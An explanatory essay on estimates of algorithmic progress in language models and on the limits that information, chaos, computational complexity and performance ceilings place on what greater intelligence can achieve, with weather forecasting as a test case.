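Researchers measure algorithmic progress in language models by how much the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that it fell by a factor of about 3 per year from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates, one from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and one from a study of prices, both between 3 and 4. Some later estimates are much higher.

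Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from families of models that a company had trained in the same way at different sizes, since only the amount of computation differs within a family. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, a developer could reach the same score with e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, times less computation each year.

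The result is very sensitive to k, because a small k means that computation explains little of the progress and software must explain the rest. Training budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, which adds k × ln 4.1 to the score. This makes it possible to work out how much of the annual gain comes from software:

| Model family used to estimate k | k | Annual fall in computation needed | Share of the gain from software |
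|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 54% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 48% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 70% |

The annual factor varies from 4 to 20, but software's share varies only from about half to 70%. The range of annual factors therefore overstates the uncertainty about whether software or hardware has mattered more. Statistical error widens both ranges, and Ho and colleagues give 1 to 50 for the factor.

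MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training computation than any before them. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold reduction per year. An average of the same lines, with more weight on the levels the author trusted more, gives a 60-fold reduction, almost four times as large.

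There are also reasons to expect this figure to be higher than the others. It measures how quickly developers match results that others have already achieved. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called distillation, and the estimate includes only the small model's computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing capabilities but doesn't by itself produce new ones. The estimate also includes the training that turns a finished text predictor into a model that reasons at length, which the older figure of 3 leaves out. Models that reason at length may use more computation to answer, and the estimate doesn't subtract that from the computation saved in training. Developers may also have tuned recent models to the tests.

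Anson Ho reviews these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Companies seldom reveal how much computation they used, and each test is useful for only a few years, so many trend lines are fitted to only a handful of points. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from these two models alone would imply that training becomes 244 million times as efficient every year. Ho's best guess is 10 times per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

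### Gains that appear only at scale

A tenfold improvement every year would make a model from six years ago a million times less efficient than one from today. But Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs, so it is hard to see which inventions could have made such a difference.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that progress by training small models with and without each of the main innovations. Most innovations saved less than half of the computation. The combined savings were also smaller than expected. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern transformer would need 21.7 times less computation than an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced, but it needed only 7.9 times less.

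But when Gundlach and colleagues chose a harder target, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, all the innovations together are worth a factor of about 3,360. The switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text together account for a factor of about 1,300, and the remaining innovations for a factor of only 2.6. The extrapolation is bold, since the 2023 budgets were more than 100,000 times those of the largest LSTM experiments, and small errors in the slopes would change the total a lot. The transformer's growing advantage within the experiments is better evidence.

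Hardware and algorithms multiply even when a method is worth the same at every scale. A method that is 10 times as efficient, on 1,000 times the hardware, does what the old method would do on 10,000 times the hardware. When the advantage also grows with scale, we can no longer divide the credit in a unique way. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient on a small computer and 40 times as efficient on one that is 1,000 times as large. The table shows how much hardware the old method would need to do as well:

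| | Small computer | Large computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 1,000 |
| New method | 10 | 40,000 |

The total improvement is a factor of 40,000 in either order, but the contribution of each change depends on which the owner makes first. Changing the method first contributes a factor of 10 and the hardware then adds 4,000, whereas buying the hardware first contributes 1,000 and the method then adds 40. The history of the field doesn't show which order is correct.

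The measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of increasingly large transformers, all of one improved type, becomes about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs. The same series stays exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison there is no progress from year to year. Using a known method on bigger computers can therefore look like continued invention of better algorithms.

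Data is another part of the explanation. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a colleague combined training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from each year. At the largest budget they tried, better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of 15 over the six years, or about 1.57 a year, far less than the factor of 44 that multiplying the two separate gains would give. The models were very small and were scored on fairly easy multiple-choice tests. Patel and his colleague suspect that selecting text carefully matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. They also think the main value of better recipes may have been to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small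 models can't detect.

These results partly reconcile the two views. The transformer was a new way for a machine to process text, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom might have hoped, but it mattered mainly because it could use enormous amounts of computation, as Sutton would have predicted. The results also suggest that a laboratory with little hardware gains much less from new algorithms than one with a lot, and that it may not recognize a good algorithm it has found.

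### Bostrom's other use of "optimization power"

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "optimization power" for something other than the size of the target an agent hits. He means the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by how skillful it is. The effort may come from the system's developers, from the rest of the world or from the system itself. He calls the system's resistance to improvement its recalcitrance, and writes

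rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Suppose developers put 100 researcher-years of work into a system each year. If doubling the system's ability takes 50 researcher-years, its ability doubles twice a year, but if it takes 200, its ability doubles every two years. In Bostrom's formula, "optimization power" means the developers' work, whereas Yudkowsky uses the term for how well the system itself steers. A chess program that nobody is working on anymore has zero optimization power in Bostrom's sense, even though it can have a great deal in Yudkowsky's.

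The two senses of optimization power are connected when a system helps to improve itself, because a system that steers better can also contribute more skillful effort. If its contribution grows in proportion to its ability and recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further) stays the same, its ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to ability, the two increases cancel out and ability grows at a constant rate.

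Epoch AI's review describes a similar calculation for software. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems did all the research, and their effort grew in proportion to efficiency, progress would keep accelerating if r is above 1 and eventually fade if it is below 1. Some estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it. Ho's figure of 10-fold annual progress would raise them, because earlier calculations assumed only 3-fold. But if much of that progress came from larger training runs rather than research, the estimates overstate the contribution of research, and AI researchers with a fixed amount of hardware would achieve less. Ho now considers a rapid software explosion less likely than he did. Better data might make up for the shortage of hardware, but nobody knows how much.

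### Letting the hardware vary during the research

Running old methods on new computers shows how much newer methods improve on them, but not what it took to find the newer ones. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever algorithms would never have appeared without cheaper computing, because researchers need a lot of trial and error that they don't describe in their papers. If so, the 43,000-fold gain in the production-planning example is partly due to hardware, even though Bixby used the same computer for every version.

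Two experiments would separate these effects. In the first, a company would train models with the methods of 2017, 2020, 2023 and 2026, each on several computing budgets up to a large one, and tune the settings for every combination so that no method fails merely because they were bad. It would repeat this with old and new data. If a new method saved the same share of computation on every budget, the company could credit it with a fixed factor. If the savings grew with the budget, as in the small experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the company would have to state the scale at which it divided the credit.

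In the second, teams of identical AI agents would look for a better algorithm for the same problem. All the teams would get equal time to think, but some would have 10 or 100 times as much computing power for their experiments. The best methods for the problem would have to be still unknown, because otherwise the agents might remember the answer from their training. The company would then test each team's best algorithm on the same computer. If the teams with little computing power found algorithms that were almost as good, better thinking could largely replace hardware in research. If they fell far behind, much of the gains counted as algorithmic in the usual comparisons would come from the computers used to discover the algorithms.

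## How far the world limits what more thinking can achieve

Faster processors, extra copies, more memory and better algorithms let a system think more, or think better, before it acts. On some tasks this changes nothing. The system may not have observed enough to know what to do. Tiny errors may grow until forecasts are useless, or the possibilities may multiply faster than computers improve. The system may already be doing as well as anyone could. These limits would remain even if it never had to wait for an experiment or ask an institution for permission, though some people think a sufficiently intelligent system could get round each of them.

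### A coin under a cup

A coin lies under a cup, and a player who wants heads can turn the coin over or leave it. If both sides are equally likely to be up, the player gets heads half the time, however long they think. Looking once gives them one bit of information, which is enough to get heads every time.

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general version of this for any system that somebody tries to control. They measure a system's disorder by its entropy:

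H = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that certainly shows heads has an entropy of 0. A blind controller acts without observing the system. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give the example of a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing. A sighted controller looks first and chooses its action accordingly, which engineers call feedback. For any controller,

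reduction in entropy ≤ largest reduction a blind controller can achieve + information observed

Turning a coin over without looking never makes the result more certain, so the blind reduction is 0 and one look can remove at most 1 bit of uncertainty. If the player could swap the coin for one that already shows heads, they wouldn't need to look.

*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, groups the occasions on which a sighted controller acts by the action it chose. Within each group the controller always does the same thing, as a blind controller might, so it can't remove more disorder than the best blind controller. Its only advantage is that knowing which group an occasion belongs to already makes us less uncertain about the system. The average drop in uncertainty is the information observed.

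A controller may achieve much less than the theorem allows. In one of the guide's examples, a computer picks five random binary digits and a player enters five of their own. If the two sets match, the computer changes its digits to 00000. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. A player who sees and copies the first four digits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The theorem allows a reduction of 5 bits, 4 for the digits observed and 1 that a blind player could achieve.

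Entropy also doesn't measure how desirable a state is. Forcing a machine with eight equally likely states into its worst state removes 3 bits of entropy, the same as forcing it into its best. Touchette and Lloyd therefore call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite to control, not the whole of it. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg later extended the analysis to a broader class of cost functions, which brings it closer to measuring what an agent might want.

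### One observed bit can unlock hundreds

One observed bit can be worth more than one bit of optimization. Suppose, for example, that a lock with a one-digit code, equally likely to be 0 or 1, protects a page of 1,000 random binary digits. An agent has 1,000 digits of its own and one try at entering the code. If it enters the right code, its digits replace those on the page. Otherwise nothing changes.

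| | Agent that guesses the code | Agent that has seen the code |
|---|---|---|
| Disorder removed, if it always writes zeros | 500 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Information it gets onto the page, if it writes a message | about 500 bits | 1,000 bits |

Observing a single bit adds about 500 bits by either count. With a 50-digit code, guessing would almost never work, and observing 50 bits would add nearly all of the 1,000 bits.

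This is consistent with the theorem because Touchette and Lloyd compare the sighted agent with the best a blind agent could do from any starting situation, not just the sighted agent's. One such situation is where the code is always 0, and there a blind agent that enters 0 also removes 1,000 bits of disorder. The theorem's limit is therefore 1,001 bits, and the sighted agent stays within it. *Proof Explained* points out that the inequality would be false if both agents had to start from the same situation.

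The two rows of the table also measure different abilities. An agent that can only wipe the page clean removes 1,000 bits of disorder but has no choice about the result. The second row measures how much an onlooker could learn about the agent's goal by reading the page, which depends on how many different results the agent can bring about. An observation that makes many more results possible can increase this measure by far more than its own size in bits.

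No amount of thinking can reveal a random code, but few things an agent wants to know are that random. For example, a chemist who knows which catalyst makes ammonia from nitrogen can use that knowledge in many factories. A system that thinks better might work out such facts from existing data, or choose more informative observations. How much it gains depends on how much unused information the data still contains, which nobody can tell from the number of bits alone.

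### Twelve bounces of a pinball

More observation brings only slow gains when small errors grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers an ideal table with three round bumpers, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the next. A ball that is slightly off course meets the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the difference in its direction afterwards is twice as large. By the time it reaches the next bumper, the error in its position has grown at least 2 × 5 ÷ 2 = 5 times. After N bounces,

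error ≥ 5^N × starting error

A starting error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper. The geometry is easy to compute, so a faster computer wouldn't help.

A better launcher would help a little. If the launcher places the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter, the error reaches 2 cm after about 3 bounces. If it is 1,000 times as precise, this takes 7 or 8 bounces. Another factor of 1,000 reduces the initial error to the width of an atom, and the error then reaches 2 cm after about 12 bounces. Each additional bounce requires 5 times the precision, or 2.3 more bits. Beyond the atomic scale, quantum mechanics prevents further improvement, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

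Heninger concludes that even a superintelligence couldn't predict the ball for more than 12 bounces. He explains that some people are still much better at pinball than others because they catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that score well and bring it back, so it spends little time among the bumpers. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* sees this as the purpose of intelligence, since an agent has to steer events and not merely predict them.

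Steering a chaotic system as it moves can take far less precision than setting its starting point. Touchette and Lloyd apply the theorem about feedback to a chaotic system that a controller keeps near a target by making small changes to one setting. If errors grow by a factor of 2^λ at each step, the controller must observe at least λ bits per step. In pinball, that is 2.3 bits per bounce. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce could in principle keep it going for 1,000 bounces by knowing its position each time to somewhat better than a fifth of the error they can tolerate. To do the same with the launch alone, they would need to be 5^1000 times as precise.

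*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies more broadly that if chaos prevented planning, it would have prevented human planning too. Anyone who thinks chaos will stop a superintelligence therefore has to show that people already exploit most of the world's predictable structure. The post adds that outside control can stabilize some chaotic systems. For example, a double pendulum stays upright if something shakes it fast enough. These are good answers to the claim that chaos makes great intelligence useless, but they don't show how many of the chaotic systems that matter can be avoided or controlled. Control also requires a physical means of acting on the system, and nobody has the means to nudge the atmosphere every few hours to keep a storm on course.

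An agent that can neither avoid nor control a chaotic system may still be able to predict its average behavior. AI Impacts notes that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the motion itself isn't. For example, a casino can't predict where the next roulette ball will land, but it makes money because it can predict the average result over many spins.

### When each addition doubles the work

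Some problems are hard even for an agent that knows everything relevant. With the best method for the travelling salesman problem, the number of steps slightly more than doubles with each added city. If a computer needs 20 days to solve the problem for 40 cities, one that is 1,000 times as fast and has enough memory could solve it for 49 in about the same time. The table shows how the growth in the number of steps determines how much a faster computer helps, for problems where today's computer can handle at most 50 elements.

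| Cost grows like | Largest problem now | With a computer 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| n | 50 | 50,000 |
| n² | 50 | about 1,580 |
| n³ | 50 | 500 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | about 60 |

Since 1,000 is roughly 2¹⁰, ten doublings of the computation required cancel the speed-up in the last row. A computer a million times as fast could handle about 70 elements. Adding processors does no better, and a better algorithm helps a lot only if it changes how the required computation grows.

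The computer scientist Edward Felten also relies on growth like this in the Princeton CITP post, which uses chess ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion. In his model of machines that design better machines, a system's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence. If it starts at 2 and the rate equals the natural logarithm, it reaches nearly 8,000 after 1,000 units of time and only about 13 times that after 10,000. If the rate were proportional to intelligence itself, growth would be exponential.

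As an expert on complexity theory, which studies how the computing time and memory needed to solve problems grow with their size, Felten finds it very plausible that machine design works like this, though he doesn't claim to know it. He wants those who predict an explosion to explain why machine design would be different. He also observes that computing power has grown about ten-billion-fold without changing the nature of human life, because people get sharply diminishing returns when they turn it into things they value, such as better health.

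The usual reply is that a good approximation is often enough. For the travelling salesman problem, Nicos Christofides found a method in 1976 that guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that the direct route between two cities is never longer than a route through a third. Its running time grows only as the cube of the number of cities. Ordinary cases can also be much easier than the worst ones. In 2006, researchers found a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest, which would have been infeasible if each point had doubled the work. The mixed-integer problems that Bixby studied are also hard in the worst case, but solvers have become enormously faster on real examples.

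Approximation doesn't help when an almost correct answer is no better than a wrong one. An encryption key with one wrong digit doesn't open the file. If someone has to try every key, a thousandfold speed-up lets them search keys only about ten binary digits longer in the same time, and the owner can cancel that gain by adding ten digits to the key. But people who design encryption look for problems that have no shortcuts and where near misses are useless, whereas an engineer designing a chip can use any design that beats the last one. Complexity theory is therefore better evidence that an AI system couldn't break every code than that it couldn't design better machines. The conflicting estimates of returns to research are more relevant to machine design.

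### Perfect play in noughts and crosses

A task may also have a best possible result that is easy to reach. A game of noughts and crosses lasts at most nine moves, so there are at most 362,880 orders in which players can fill the board. A computer can check them all in a moment, and many children learn to play perfectly. Two perfect players always draw, so a player with a thousand times the computing power, or a far better understanding of strategy, still could not beat a perfect player.

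A tic-tac-toe player who already plays perfectly can do better against a weaker opponent only by understanding that opponent. Opening in the center and opening in a corner are both perfect moves, because neither loses if the player makes no mistakes later. But four of the eight replies to a center opening let the opponent draw, while only one reply to a corner opening does. A corner opening is therefore better against an opponent who replies at random.

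Chess programs may be nearing a performance ceiling in some positions, since perfect endgame tables now add almost nothing to Stockfish's results. AI Impacts applies the idea to human skills in general. If people were far below the ceiling on many important skills, they would be at a serious disadvantage against machines that weren't. Chaos keeps the ceiling low for some of these skills, because nobody can plan around events that nobody can predict. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, which implies that the ceiling for that skill is low.

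A limit on how well one task can be done need not limit what an agent can achieve overall. An investor who can't predict tomorrow's share prices any better can start a company instead. Similarly, Kasparov could have acted outside the chess game by kicking Deep Blue off the table. The limit matters most when the agent has to do that particular task, or when every alternative is tightly limited too.

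### Amodei's marginal returns

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei tried to work out which tasks more intelligence would speed up. He borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good if it has run out of planes. Amodei proposed similarly asking what else is in short supply when a system already has a great deal of intelligence.

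Amodei named five limits on what intelligence can achieve. Physical processes take time, such as the days that cells need to grow. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but few new measurements. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and distrust. And some physical laws can't be broken. He expected these limits to matter most at first, and greater intelligence to make it possible to get around many of them over time, for example by designing experiments that need fewer steps. He thought AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

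Amodei's account is more useful than a general claim that intelligence has high or low returns, because it allows the returns to differ between tasks. But it is easy to explain any result afterwards by naming whichever factor was scarce, so a fair test needs a prediction made in advance. By Amodei's reasoning, chaos and gaps in the observations should limit weather forecasting, so better thinking should extend forecasts only slightly.

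Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures while using far less computation. The AI models learned from about 40 years of reanalysis, a record that combines observations with a physics-based model. Earlier researchers had doubted that anyone could forecast well from past data alone, and one estimate was that it would take about 10³⁰ years of data. That estimate was for a method that looks for a past day closely resembling today, so the apparent shortage of data was partly a weakness of the method.

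The improvement didn't come from following the weather in more detail. The AI model Pangu-Weather has four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0. The 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, so its errors have more chances to build up, but a smaller experiment suggests another cause. It used a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at short intervals forecast the slow ones about seven times worse than a network trained on only the slow ones at longer intervals. Errors grow fastest at small scales, and a network trained without those scales can learn their average effect on the large ones without also learning how the small scales magnify errors.

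The drawback is that the AI models do not reproduce the butterfly effect, in which a tiny disturbance quickly grows into a large one, and they have trouble with extreme weather unlike anything in their training data. These weaknesses may not matter to a forecaster who wants next week's pressure map, but they should concern anyone planning for a record-breaking storm.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, studied how far ahead the weather could be forecast from better starting conditions. They cite an earlier estimate that making starting errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts to only about 15 days, close to the traditional limit of two weeks. They took GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, and adjusted its starting conditions for dates throughout 2020 until its forecasts matched what had happened. The adjustments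 cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 of the forecasts, which used longer adjustments, the predictions stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim needed to know the weather that followed to find the starting conditions, as if they had already seen the code in the lock example. Some of their adjustments corrected faults in GraphCast rather than errors in the observations. When they gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

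Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large-scale weather only weakly, in which case the two-week limit is too pessimistic. Work by Hassanzadeh and colleagues gives reason for caution, because errors would grow slowly in a model that learned from coarse data whether or not they do in the atmosphere. To test this, researchers could give the adjusted starting conditions to a detailed physics-based model, which does have the butterfly effect, and see whether the forecasts stay accurate for as long. They could also try to find such conditions using only observations available before each forecast begins. If that added a week or more to real forecasts, much of the supposed limit on prediction would have come from people not making full use of their data.

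Weather forecasting so far fits Amodei's account fairly well. Better methods have made forecasts more accurate with less computation, but nobody has shown a real-time forecast of individual weather systems a month ahead. These results come from specialized networks, though, so they don't test what a generally more intelligent forecaster could do. Nobody could have predicted from his list, either, that 40 years of data would be enough.

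Mathematics is a natural comparison because finding a proof doesn't require new measurements or waiting for physical events. The account predicts high returns to more thinking in mathematics, and people and AI systems solved a quarter of the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* within about two months. But we can't use Amodei's five factors or any existing theory of computational hardness to determine which of the remaining conjectures need more thinking, which need a new idea, and which have no proof short enough to find.
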